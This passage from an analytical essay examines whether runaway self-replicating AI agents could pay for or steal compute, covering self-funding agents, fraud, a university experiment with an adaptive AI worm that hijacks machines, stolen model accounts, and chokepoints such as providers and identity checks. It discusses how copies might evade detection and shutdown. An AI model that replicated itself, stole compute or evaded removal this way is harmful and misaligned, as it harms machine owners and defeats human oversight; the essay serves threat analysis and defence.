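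Brand and Burnham (2026) similarly argue in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in such benchmarks are so well defined and self-contained that even a high score would not mean an AI system could do a whole job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

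### Agents built to fund themselves

A few people have tried the experiment. In February 2026 the entrepreneur Sigil Wen announced Automaton, an open-source agent that holds a cryptocurrency wallet, pays its own bills and can copy itself. In the project's description, Wen states his version of the budget rule: "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview, reports his claims that thousands of the agents were already running, competing to make money on prediction markets and by selling software, and that they used up $1,000 of server credit within minutes. The figures are Wen's own, and they don't show how much the agents earned.

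Wen presents the project as a safety measure, because he would rather autonomous AI develop in the open than in secret. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, tried to talk him out of it, according to *Personality Self-Replicators*.

The most detailed account of an agent's finances comes from samiopenlife, an anonymous, unverified blog written in the voice of an AI agent. It reports that the agent spent $2,370 over 79 days, or $30 a day, and earned $50. All five of the agent's sources of income failed within the first 40 days. One platform suspended its account without giving a reason, a marketplace for agents rejected all its bids, and another marketplace never sent it a customer. Most of the failures happened because platforms would not deal with the agent or nobody wanted to hire it, and they had little to do with its intelligence.

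Other results look better over short periods. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about $1.19 an hour, just enough to rent an A100 at the low end of the price range, but nothing else. One good week is little evidence that such income would last, especially if the platform objected to so many machine-written posts. Qu and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long in realistic conditions, and that the field has no good benchmark that measures revenue and costs together.

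Newer models can at least plan a more plausible business. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the newsletter's author asked Fable 5.2 for a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment salespeople about upcoming park and water projects. It then read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. An income of $20,000 a year is $2.28 an hour, slightly more than the rent on an A100. But the $20,000 was only a target, and the business had a human owner who could open a bank account and sign a contract.

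### Fraud as a source of income

All the income discussed so far is or could be lawful. A copy could also run scams, as *Personality Self-Replicators* expects some to do. A scammer doesn't have to deliver work that a client would accept, which is the main obstacle to freelancing, so fraud raises the surplus. But it also raises the rate of removal, because victims complain and give banks and hosting companies a reason to act.

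In the earlier example, a copy with a surplus of $1 an hour and an average life of 30 days had an R of about 2.9. If fraud tripled the surplus but cut the copy's life to a week, R would fall to 2. The population would nevertheless grow faster, doubling in about five days instead of eleven, because each copy could pay for a new one in a third of the time. Fraud lowers R whenever it shortens the copies' lives by a larger factor than it raises the surplus, but it can still speed up growth as long as R stays above 1. No published experiment seems to have measured how much fraud would change the surplus or lifespan of agents acting alone, and such an experiment would be hard to run ethically.

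### Who owns the compute

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. These estimates use incomplete data on chip purchases and convert different chips into H100-equivalents, a unit that only roughly reflects their usefulness.

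AI chips are often owned by one company and used by another. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and both rent nearly all of it. So there is a large rental market, and Epoch AI finds that much of the world's AI compute is outside the leading AI developers.

The 26,000 H100s that Palisade's simulated population would occupy are only about 1.5% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025, so a population of agents could become a serious problem before the world ran out of GPUs. Rental costs would stop its growth much sooner, since those copies would need to earn at least $570 million a year to cover them. Ownership of GPUs is also concentrated, so a few providers could decide together not to rent to such agents.

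### How soon capable models fit on consumer hardware

An agent that can run on a home computer doesn't need to rent compute, though it still needs a computer to run on. Epoch treats models of up to 40 billion parameters as small enough for the RTX 5090, a high-end gaming card. Both of the smaller Qwen models that copied themselves in Palisade's tests are below that limit. In results from early May 2026, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released the previous November. On this one task, a model small enough for a consumer card overtook one of the best closed models less than six months after the closed model's release.

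However, Palisade ran Qwen3.6-27B on an A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, and a 5090 has 32. The model's weights need about 54 gigabytes at the usual precision, so a home user would have to compress them, which can make a model less reliable. Earning enough to pay for its own compute also takes a wider range of skills than breaking into a deliberately weak server. Open models of all sizes have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), but that average includes models far too big for a gaming card.

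At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 5090 running at full power uses about 9 cents of electricity an hour, or $750 a year. That is less than a tenth of the price of the cheapest A100 rental. The computer's owner pays this bill, though, so the copy needs an owner who either agrees to host it or hasn't noticed it.

### Whether falling prices remove the barrier

Wen expects agents to outnumber people eventually as the cost of running models falls, which would make rent a temporary obstacle. Prices are already falling. Fable 5.2 costs considerably less than Fable 5.1, which was released about two months earlier. It is hard to make a copy run out of money if it pays only a few cents an hour while waiting for work.

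But growth depends on the surplus, y − c, and cheaper compute tends to lower both terms. When AI makes logos cheaper to produce, every seller can charge less for them. A copy gains from falling costs only while its customers still pay close to a human price. That period could be long enough to matter, since an agent that can do a human freelancer's $200 project for $20 starts with a wide margin. Compute prices may not fall steadily either. *The Epoch Brief* discusses the possibility of a compute shortage, even though the largest cloud companies are on course to invest $770 billion in 2026.

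Falling prices are therefore more certain to help a copy keep running than to help it multiply. A copy with modest savings can last longer when its running costs drop, but to multiply it still has to earn more than it spends.

### Whether copies would ruin their own market

Copies that run the same model have the same skills, so they would tend to offer the same services and push down the price. Suppose customers spend a total of $10,000 an hour on some service, and the copies share it equally. With the costs in the earlier example and an average life of 30 days, each copy needs $1.50 an hour for rent and about 35 cents towards its replacement, or about $1.85 in total. The population would level off at about 5,400 copies. Its growth would follow the same S-shaped curve as Slammer and the rabbits, but the limit would be customers' spending instead of the number of vulnerable machines or the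 amount of grass.

Competition from agents that work for people could lower the limit much further. *Personality Self-Replicators* rightly says that agents can afford to work for far less than a human, and argues that this lets them compete. But a company can run the same model on the same GPU without losing copies to removal. In the example, the company can accept any price above $1.50 an hour, whereas the runaway copies need $1.85 just to maintain their numbers. At $1.60, they would slowly die out even though each of them was making a profit. However, the company also has costs that the copies don't, such as staff, taxes and a return for investors. If these came to more than 35 cents an hour, as they easily could, the runaway copies might win on price.

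Unlike rabbits that have run out of grass, agents can switch to other work when one market fills up. Demand for freelance work is changing quickly enough to create openings. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting between services and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. The study covered human freelancers, so it doesn't show how much of that money an unsupervised agent could earn. But it suggests that the total available isn't fixed, and that competition would be more likely to slow a population of capable agents than to stop it.

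## Stolen compute: whether theft removes the cost

An agent that steals its compute doesn't need customers or a bank account. This is a serious objection to the argument from scarcity, because viruses, invasive species and computer worms don't pay for what they use either. In the budget rule, theft cuts both the running cost c and the cost K of a new copy to zero, so the rule no longer limits growth.

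*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a June 2026 preprint by Guan, Blanchard and others, supports this objection with an experiment. The team, led from the University of Toronto, built a worm that runs its own language model on stolen processors. They put the attacker's extra cost for each additional machine at zero.

### The Toronto worm

The worm uses an open model from 2025 that fits on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The researchers wrote an elaborate harness for the model instead of training it further. The harness divides each attack into stages, records what has already failed and supplies reference material when needed.

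The researchers released the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that resembled a company's, with servers, workstations and small devices such as a printer and a camera. They designated five machines as having GPUs. They planted at least one weakness in every machine, chosen from lists of flaws common in real organisations, and none of the machines ran antivirus software or any other active defence. Each of the 15 runs began with a single copy of the worm on a separate machine and lasted seven days without human help.

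| Stage | Average per run | Share of the 33 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly identified the weakness | 31.3 | 95% |
| Took full control | 23.1 | 70% |
| Started a new copy | 20.4 | 62% |

In the preprint, the researchers report that the worm took over 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70%. The higher figure is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 correctly identified weaknesses, so they seem to have used the wrong total. The longest chains reached seven generations, and the average run reached about five.

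Single attempts often failed, usually because the model wrote faulty code after choosing a sensible plan. The researchers give a success rate of 44% per attempt, though their counts for individual machines total 337 successes in 996 attempts, or 34%. The worm made up for this through repeated attempts, since a machine that had resisted one copy would later face another, which might take a different approach. The worm compromised one web server in all 15 runs, but it succeeded only once in about 50 attempts on each of two other machines.

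Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm took control in 41 of 67 attempts when its reference material included public write-ups of those flaws. Slammer depended on one flaw, so a single patch could protect every machine it was able to infect, but no single patch would do that against a worm that can use many kinds of weakness, including new ones.

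### Who supplied the processors

A printer can't run a language model, so copies of the worm on machines without GPUs send their reasoning requests to copies on machines with GPUs. This lets the worm attack other computers from almost any machine.

In the 15 main runs, however, none of the 33 machines had a real GPU. The researchers served all the runs at once from a shared pool of 30 GPUs, which comes to two GPUs per run, or about ten requests at a time. The worm had this capacity from the first hour, and taking over a machine labelled as having a GPU did not increase it. The main runs therefore tested whether the worm could break in and copy itself, but not whether it could run on stolen compute.

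The researchers' claim that the worm has no single point of failure was also not tested, because every request travelled back through the chain of parent copies to the first machine, and from there to the pool. Switching off that machine would have cut every copy off from the model.

In a separate test on real GPUs, the researchers gave the agent administrator logins for the five GPU machines, so it did not have to break in. It had to install itself, start the model on the new machine's GPU and launch a copy that used that model. This worked in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%), though with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 80%. On the same machines, a copy that relied on the shared pool started in 30 of 32 attempts. Most of the gap came from setting up the model, which was also the hard part in Palisade's experiments.

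A reader of *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here*, a forum post about the experiment, objected that the worm had not truly replicated itself because the researchers had provided central compute. The objection was largely right about the main runs, but the reader withdrew it after the poster replied that the worm used whatever compute it found on the machines it attacked. The test with real GPUs left out the break-in, so neither it nor the main runs covered the whole cycle of taking over a GPU machine, starting the model there and using it to attack the next one. Palisade's chain across four rented machines completed that cycle, although each copy already had its target's address.

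### A doubling time of 38 hours

In an average run, the Toronto worm went from one copy to about 21 in 168 hours, doubling about every 38 hours. Slammer, which at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, was about 16,000 times as fast, mainly because it sent the same packet to every address, whereas the Toronto worm needed hundreds of model calls for each target. The researchers point out that the slower spread gives defenders more time to respond.

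Growth was roughly linear at first and then slowed, which the average doesn't show. The worm took about five days to reach half the network, or about one new machine every seven hours if the pace was even. At that pace, the population would go from one copy to two in about seven hours but would need about 58 hours to go from eight to sixteen. A population keeps doubling at a steady rate only if each new copy adds to the pace, and here the new copies seem to have added little. One likely reason is that the worm took the easy machines first and left the hard ones for later copies. The pool may also have slowed growth, since all the copies had to share about ten requests at a time.

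The comparison with Slammer also leaves out the size of the network. A worm can double only about five times among 33 machines, while Slammer doubled more than sixteen times, so the slowdown near the end accounts for much more of the Toronto average. But every machine in Toronto was vulnerable, while very few of the addresses Slammer tried belonged to vulnerable machines. An AI worm on the open Internet would have to use model calls on machines it could never enter. The 38-hour figure therefore applies to one small, undefended network, and faster hardware or better models could shorten it.

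The main runs can't provide a value for R, because nobody was removing copies, but they do suggest how long a copy would have to last. If the count rose evenly for five days and more slowly for two, the copies ran for about 80 copy-days in total and made 20 new copies, or one for every four days a copy ran. Early copies did better than later ones because easy targets were still free. In the same conditions, R would average above 1 only if copies survived for longer than about four days.

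In one run, which the researchers excluded from their results, they accidentally packaged a file of administrator passwords with the worm. The copies found the passwords, shared them and spread rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers stopped the copies by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords and spread through the network again. Removing nearly every copy achieved little because the conditions that kept R above 1 had not changed.

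### A capacity limit instead of a price

The claim that stolen compute has zero marginal cost is correct about the attacker's cash, since the machine's owner pays for the electricity and loses the use of the hardware. But a stolen GPU still has an opportunity cost, because the attacker can't use it for something profitable while it is searching for new targets. One reader of *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here* thought that mining cryptocurrency would be by far the most natural goal for such a worm. An attacker who wants income would have to weigh spreading against earning, a tradeoff that doesn't arise if the worm's only goal is to spread.

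However, theft doesn't increase what a GPU can do. In the Toronto pool, an A100 handled about three requests at once and a newer workstation card about six. A captured printer gives the worm another place to attack from but no more reasoning capacity. Once the copies are using all the GPUs they have, additional copies only make the queue longer. The R that matters in the long run is therefore the number of further GPUs, not machines, that each stolen GPU lets the worm steal before its owner takes it back. The population can keep growing only if that number is above one.

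The Toronto results allow a rough estimate of how hard that is. Two GPUs' worth of reasoning produced 23.1 takeovers in a week, or about 11.6 per GPU. If this rate holds and the worm starts its model on 68.8% of the GPU machines it takes over, the time one GPU needs to gain another depends on the share of vulnerable machines with a suitable GPU.

| Share of vulnerable machines with a suitable GPU | Takeovers needed for one more working GPU | Time needed by one GPU |
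|---|---|---|
| 15% (5 of 33, as in the test network) | about 10 | about 6 days |
| 1% | about 145 | about 3 months |
| 0.1% | about 1,450 | about 2.4 years |

R, counted in GPUs, is above 1 only if the worm keeps stolen GPUs for longer than the time in the last column. The estimate favors the worm by assuming that every machine is as vulnerable and as easy to find as those in the laboratory. It may also underestimate the worm, because a lone copy could not have kept two GPUs busy in the first hours of a run. GPUs also tend to be housed together, so a worm that got into a research cluster would find far more of them than the average suggests.

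A worm would be limited by how many GPUs it could reach and keep control of long before it ran out of suitable ones. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* estimates in an appendix that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, most of them able to run the worm's model. The revenue and prices given there imply slightly fewer, between 12 and 19 million. One in a thousand of these would be at least 12,000 GPUs, which could answer at least 36,000 requests at a time.

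A worm may find it harder to keep these GPUs than to reach them. GPUs of this class cost $25,000 to $40,000 each, and most of their owners either use them heavily or rent them out. An owner may not notice a worm on a neglected office computer for months, but loses money every hour that an expensive GPU's output is lost. The forum post similarly suggests that a worm's heavy use of compute could attract attention, as could the large amount of network traffic from copies without a model of their own. It adds that a worm could work more slowly to be less noticeable. But a worm that works at half speed gains GPUs half as fast, so its R rises only if it keeps its stolen GPUs more than twice as long.

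Air and colleagues note that the hardware barrier could fall, because small open models are improving quickly and a capable system could switch to one that needs less compute. If a good enough model ran on an ordinary gaming card, the share of suitable machines might rise from 1% to 15%, and the time needed to gain another GPU would fall from three months to six days. People also watch their gaming computers less closely than cloud companies watch their GPUs.

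### Illicit cryptocurrency mining

Criminals have stolen compute on a large scale for years to mine cryptocurrency. Mining means solving mathematical puzzles that secure a currency's records, in return for new coins. It requires electricity and hardware, and a criminal can avoid paying for either by running the mining program on other people's computers.

In *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019) analysed about 4.5 million malware samples from 2007 to 2019. They identified 1.2 million malicious mining programs (this counts distinct programs, not infected computers). By tracing payments to the criminals' wallets, they found that illicit mining had produced more than 4.3% of the circulating supply of Monero, a cryptocurrency popular with criminals. They estimated total revenue at nearly $58 million, though the true amount depends on when the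 criminals sold their coins.

Together, all the campaigns earned $58 million over twelve years, or less than $5 million a year, a modest return on so much theft. Illicit mining persisted and some campaigns earned millions, but the miners never became dominant.

Stealing a computer to mine cryptocurrency was worthwhile only if the computer suited the task. Bitcoin miners moved to specialised chips, which made ordinary computers useless for mining it. From 2014, new currencies used puzzles that need memory as well as processing power, so ordinary machines could compete again. Criminals shifted to these currencies, and Monero became their favourite. The strongest AI models resemble Bitcoin because they need hardware that few victims have. Small open models could come to resemble Monero, running well enough on ordinary computers to make stealing them worthwhile.

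Heavy use also exposed the miners, because mining slows a computer down and its user may notice. Most miners also join a pool, a service that combines the work of many computers and divides the reward, and some pools ban accounts that behave like a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. Users of criminal forums considered a botnet of fewer than 2,000 machines a good compromise between earning more and lasting longer. This limits the size of each operation, but many small operations can run at the same time.

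A mining campaign has to use a pool to get paid, and the pool can detect it and cut it off. An AI worm that only spreads doesn't need payment, so it might only have to evade the owners of the machines and networks it uses. But it needs far better hardware than a Monero miner, and the owners of that hardware watch it more closely.

### Stolen model accounts

Criminals also steal access to the hosted models that file-only copies depend on. In May 2024 Sysdig, a cloud security company, described attackers who had obtained a victim's cloud login details and tried to use the Claude models available through the account. They planned to sell the access to other criminals while the victim paid the bill. Sysdig called this "LLMjacking" and estimated that it could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day.

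That amount was a worst-case estimate rather than an observed loss. It assumed that an attacker uses up the victim's quota in several regions at once, according to Security Boulevard's *Novel LLMjacking Attacks Target Cloud-Based AI Models* (2024). By September, the estimate for newer models had passed $100,000 a day, according to Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024). Attacks had become more frequent, and attackers were trying to enable models that the victims had not been using. Some wanted free access for themselves, while others sold it to people whom a provider had banned or who lived in sanctioned countries.

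MSSP Alert, a trade publication, reports that one victim owed $30,000 after three hours. That is $10,000 an hour, more than twice the hourly rate of the $100,000 estimate, so the supposed worst case was not a firm upper limit.

At the earlier estimate of $10.80 an hour for a busy file-only copy, an account with $46,000 of quota a day could run about 180 copies, and $10,000 an hour would cover more than 900. A population of file-only agents could therefore grow quickly on a few stolen accounts without acquiring any GPUs.

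But a quota is also a capacity limit, and using all of it attracts attention. Security Boulevard notes that an attacker who uses up the quota stops the victim from using the models, so the victim may find out before any bill arrives. MSSP Alert mentions two other signs, abnormal logins and sudden rises in consumption. A thief who takes less may go unnoticed for longer, but then the account supports fewer copies.

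The Toronto worm didn't use stolen accounts, because the researchers wanted to show that it could run without any model provider. They expect that a future worm could use both hijacked GPUs and stolen accounts, by collecting login details from the machines it takes over. A shortage of GPUs would limit such a worm less, since it could use hosted models where it found no GPUs, but the copies using hosted models would again depend on a provider.

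## Chokepoints: accounts, hosts, payments and model providers

A copy that runs on a stolen model account stops when the provider closes the account, which takes far less effort than patching 75,000 servers. The account is therefore a possible chokepoint, something that a replicator can't do without and that few enough parties control for them to cut it off. A chokepoint has to pass four tests:

1. The replicator needs it to run or to copy itself.
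2. Few parties hold it.
3. Those parties are able and willing to act.
4. A substitute is slow or costly to find.

The number of companies controlling a chokepoint matters because a runaway agent needs only one of them to accept it. If three companies sell a service and each turns away 90% of runaway agents, an agent that tries all three succeeds 27% of the time. With 300 companies that each turn away 99%, an agent that tries them all succeeds 95% of the time. Both figures assume that the companies decide independently. Sharing a list of refused customers would make them act more like a single company, which could partly offset their large number.

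Cutting copies off can lower R even if most of them eventually find a substitute. Some run out of money while they search, and the others spend money on the search that they could have spent on new copies.

### Chokepoints in earlier malware

Rabbits had no supplier who could cut them off, and the Slammer worm needed only vulnerable servers and a network. But some later malware depended on things that defenders could take over.

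WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded $300 in bitcoin to restore them, began spreading on 12 May 2017. Within days it had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in English hospitals. Each copy first tried to contact a long, meaningless web domain, and stopped if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that nobody owned the domain and registered it for about $11 on the day the worm began spreading, without knowing that this would halt it. After that, new copies that could reach the domain shut down.

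The domain passed all four tests, but only because of how the worm was written. Every copy checked that one address, which a single person now held, and no copy could look for another. Within days, however, other people had released versions with a different domain or none at all. In August 2018 a variant stopped production at several plants of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

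Conficker appeared in November 2008, a month after Microsoft had patched the flaw it used, and infected millions of Windows computers. Each day, its copies calculated 250 domain names from the date and checked them for instructions. Microsoft, security firms and domain registries worked out the formula and began registering the names before the worm's creators could. In March 2009 the creators responded with a version that generated 50,000 names a day under more than 100 domain endings. The defenders had to block all of them, because the creators needed only one to send instructions.

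Defenders largely succeeded in cutting Conficker off from the domain names it used to receive instructions, and its creators eventually abandoned it. Losing the domains made the worm much less dangerous but removed hardly any copies, because they could keep running without them. Removing the copies required millions of owners to clean or replace their machines, and nearly a million computers were still infected in 2015.

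Emotet, which began in 2014 as a program for stealing bank logins, spread through e-mails from infected computers. Its operators sold access to those computers to other criminals. In January 2021, police from eight countries seized its servers and made arrests. By then it had infected about 1.6 million machines in less than a year. The police used the servers to send the copies an update that deleted them on 25 April. That November Emotet returned, after another criminal network installed a new version on computers it already controlled. The police had removed most of the copies, but enough of the people behind them were still free to start again. *Personality Self-Replicators* cites the case as a warning about how much it can take to suppress a replicator.

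Malware therefore had chokepoints too, but file-only agents depend on theirs much more. All three of these programs ran on their victims' processors, without an account or a bill to pay. A file-only agent needs its model provider for every decision, so it stops as soon as it loses access, whereas Conficker's copies ran for years after they were cut off from their instructions.

### Five possible chokepoints for AI agents

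| Possible chokepoint | What a file-only copy needs | What a weight-carrying copy needs | Main substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model providers | A hosted model for every decision | Nothing | Another provider, or open weights on a GPU |
| Cloud hosts | A cheap server | A server with a suitable GPU | Another host, or a stolen or privately owned machine |
| Payment services | A way to pay for the server and the model | A way to pay for the GPU | Cryptocurrency, gifts or theft |
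| Domain and network operators | A constant connection to the model | A connection to spread and to earn money | Another network or domain |
| Chip supply | Chips that the provider already has | A chip that somebody already owns | Older chips, or chips in another country |

Model providers are the best chokepoint for file-only copies. Few companies offer the strongest models, and a provider can close an account in moments and has good reasons to, including unpaid bills and damage to its reputation. *Personality Self-Replicators* expects that such measures would only partly work, because an agent can switch to another model or provider. But Fable 5.2 passed about twice as many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects as the next model, so a copy that lost access to it might earn only about half as much. If the copy's surplus was small, that loss could push R below 1.

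Open models weaken model providers as a chokepoint. Any company with suitable hardware can host an open model, so the number of providers grows, and a developer who has released the weights can't recall them. An agent that carries its own weights doesn't need a model provider.

Cloud hosts can shut down a server as easily as a model provider can close an account. *Personality Self-Replicators* considers this effective against an agent that is visible on the open web and uses an ordinary host. But a file-only copy can use almost any host, and some offer small servers for free. The essay also describes Moltbunker, a project advertised as letting agents run and copy themselves across many machines with no central gatekeeper. It considers the project probably a cryptocurrency scam, but finds it plausible that a working equivalent would appear within a year.

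A copy that needs a GPU has fewer hosts to choose from, but still many. Nexithon Technologies' *Hyperbolic's $30M Bet That GPU Capacity Becomes a Traded Market* (2026) reports that more than 300 providers sell GPU capacity. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, so they could keep runaway agents off most GPUs, but an agent that needs only one or two can rent them elsewhere. Hyperbolic offers idle GPUs from about 30 smaller providers through a single interface. Such a service makes it easier for an agent to find another host, but it can also refuse an agent on behalf of all 30 providers. Some companies also want to rent out people's gaming computers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks*, though they have yet to show that this is profitable.

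Payment services are a good chokepoint for agents that use ordinary money, because banks and card companies can freeze accounts and already check their customers' identities. Cryptocurrency is harder to block. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that anyone can create new tokens easily, so agents might move to new ones faster than anyone could shut down the old ones. However, a token is useful to an agent only if a host or model provider accepts it, or if somebody will exchange it for money they accept. Banks have less control as more GPU providers accept established cryptocurrencies directly.

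Domain and network operators have less power over AI agents than they had over WannaCry. A runaway agent doesn't need a domain name to run, though it may need a website to attract customers. Internet providers and companies that deliver web traffic could filter out some agents, but they would have to distinguish them from the many legitimate programs that call the same models. If an agent's model weights are stored on the machine it runs on, disconnecting that machine stops that copy from spreading and earning money, but the model can keep running.

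### The case for controlling compute

The production of advanced chips is more concentrated than any of these services. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that four properties make compute an especially good point of control for governments. It is detectable, because large AI projects use thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a chip is a physical object that its owner can withhold, whereas data and trained models are easy to copy. It is quantifiable, because people can measure and report how much is used. And its supply chain is concentrated, with a few companies dominating chip design, manufacturing and the most advanced lithography (the process that prints circuits onto silicon).

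The argument is mainly about large-scale compute, especially for training the most capable models. Sastry and colleagues advise governments to exempt small-scale compute from such controls and say that small uses with major risks probably need other measures. One copy of Qwen3.5-122B running on two H100s is a small use, and a large population of copies might look like thousands of unrelated small customers.

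Some of the four properties still hold at this scale. Exclusion still works because each copy that carries its own weights needs a GPU with spare capacity, however freely the weights circulate. A host can also still measure how much compute a customer uses, though it can't tell from the amount alone whether the customer is a runaway agent or a student with a research project. Detection from outside is weakened the most, because a single GPU uses less electricity than a kettle and doesn't need the conspicuous power supply that thousands of chips in one building do.

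The concentration of chip manufacturing mostly gives control over chips that haven't been made yet. If chip companies stopped selling, the millions of data-centre GPUs already in use would keep running for years. Restricting chip supply can therefore limit the eventual size of an agent population, but it can do little to lower R during a particular outbreak.

The US restrictions on chip exports to China show how quickly buyers can find substitutes. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), chip imports rose sharply in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand as the restrictions tightened. Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips could apparently still rent time on them in data centres abroad. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* also mentions continuing claims of black-market sales. Those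 buyers had lawyers, staff and far more money than a runaway agent is likely to have, but they also wanted far more chips, which made them easier to stop than a buyer who needs only two.

### The 2024 exchange on paying for compute

In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) argued that AI safety researchers were neglecting agents that could copy themselves and adapt in the wild. He expected exponential growth once an agent could reliably earn enough to rent a GPU, about $1 an hour in his example. He thought the population would probably level off but could then persist like an endemic virus, since one surviving copy would be enough to restart it. The post prompted a long discussion on LessWrong, an online forum, about whether anyone could stop agents from obtaining compute.

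A sceptic replied that such agents would live at the fringes of society. They would have far less compute than the leading AI companies, and people would constantly try to shut them down. Agents numerous enough to do a lot of work would also be easier to detect. The sceptic conceded that it would be hard to stop them from making money through crime, but thought it would be relatively easy to stop them from paying for compute.

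Another commenter doubted this, because blocking the payments would mean controlling everyone who buys or rents a server with eight H100s. A third pointed to the many untracked GPUs around the world, in data centres and gaming computers, and said that buyers could get them with hardly any identity checks. Agents of roughly human ability, this commenter argued, might therefore be hard to shut down completely even if governments made a concerted effort. Someone else wrote that they had rented three eight-H100 servers the previous week without any identity check.

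Those 24 H100s could run 12 copies of Qwen3.5-122B for $60 to $96 an hour, but they could not run the largest models. One participant estimated that a hypothetical model with 10 trillion parameters might run on 20 such servers, or 160 GPUs. The speed of an ordinary data-centre connection between the servers would be borderline. At the same prices, a single copy would cost $400 to $640 an hour, and a customer who rents 160 GPUs is much easier to notice.

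The commenter who stressed untracked GPUs accepted that people could certainly limit the scale of such operations, and thought that the world could shut runaway agents out of most of the GPU supply. The commenter also expected the agents' position to get worse as people handled new chips more carefully. So the sceptic was probably right that large payments for compute are easy to block, and the others were probably right that small ones aren't. R could then be above 1 while the population of agents is small, and fall as the population grows and attracts attention, much as R fell for rabbits when they ran out of grass. Such a population could persist, but would be unlikely to become dominant.

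### Identity checks for cloud customers

Lawmakers have done little to close the gap that the participants described. A January 2024 proposal from the US Commerce Department would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to identify their foreign customers and report deals that could let those customers train large AI models with potential for malicious use, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). The identity checks would have applied to anyone renting a server, so they would have covered file-only copies too.

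The proposal does not appear to have become law. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation, describes it as not yet enacted, and FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) lists no final rule. The executive order behind the proposal still seems to be in force, since a March notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists it among the measures against foreign cyberattacks.

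A newer American rule, in force since 19 November 2026, does require some checks on people who rent AI chips, but it is meant to stop companies in China and other listed countries from renting chips they aren't allowed to buy. Suppliers have to ask whether a foreign data centre's customers belong to such companies, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A supplier needs a licence if the data centre will give these companies more computing power than a set threshold.

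That threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That many chips could run 375 copies of Qwen3.5-122B. These copies would trigger the rule only if they rented their GPUs in one data centre, or several linked ones, on behalf of companies from the listed countries. The 13,000 copies in Palisade's simulation would use about 35 times as many chips, but the rule would not apply to them if they rented in the name of a French company.

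The rule may not survive in its present form either. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department used to say that renting out computing capacity was not an export. The department had also supported a bill that would give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that the department is accepting comments until 18 January 2027.

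The European Union does not seem to have a general rule requiring cloud companies to identify their customers either. Its 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires domain registries and registrars to verify the details of people who register domain names. EU rules against money laundering are also due to ban anonymous accounts at companies that handle cryptocurrency from July 2027. These measures could make it harder for a runaway agent to register a domain name or exchange cryptocurrency for euros, but neither stops it from renting a server.

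How well identity checks would work is also uncertain. The models the AI Security Institute tested in early 2025 failed a simulated identity check every time, so even a simple check might have stopped agents that acted alone. But newer models may do better, and a human helper could rent the server for the agent. Checks at sign-up also wouldn't stop an agent from using a stolen account, because the real owner has already passed them.

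### The cost to legitimate users

Taking over WannaCry's domain cost $11 and harmed nobody, because the domain had no legitimate users. The chokepoints for AI agents all have many legitimate users. Hyperbolic alone claims about 250,000 developers, and blocking the whole service to stop a few runaway copies would cut them all off.

Even a fairly accurate test for accounts run by runaway agents could harm many people. Suppose that one in 10,000 accounts running agents belongs to a runaway, and that a provider's test catches 99% of these but also flags 1% of legitimate accounts. Closing every flagged account would shut down about 100 legitimate ones for each runaway. Staff could review the accounts first, but a runaway copy could move to another provider during the delay. Companies also lose money when they turn away paying customers, which makes them less willing to act on weak evidence.

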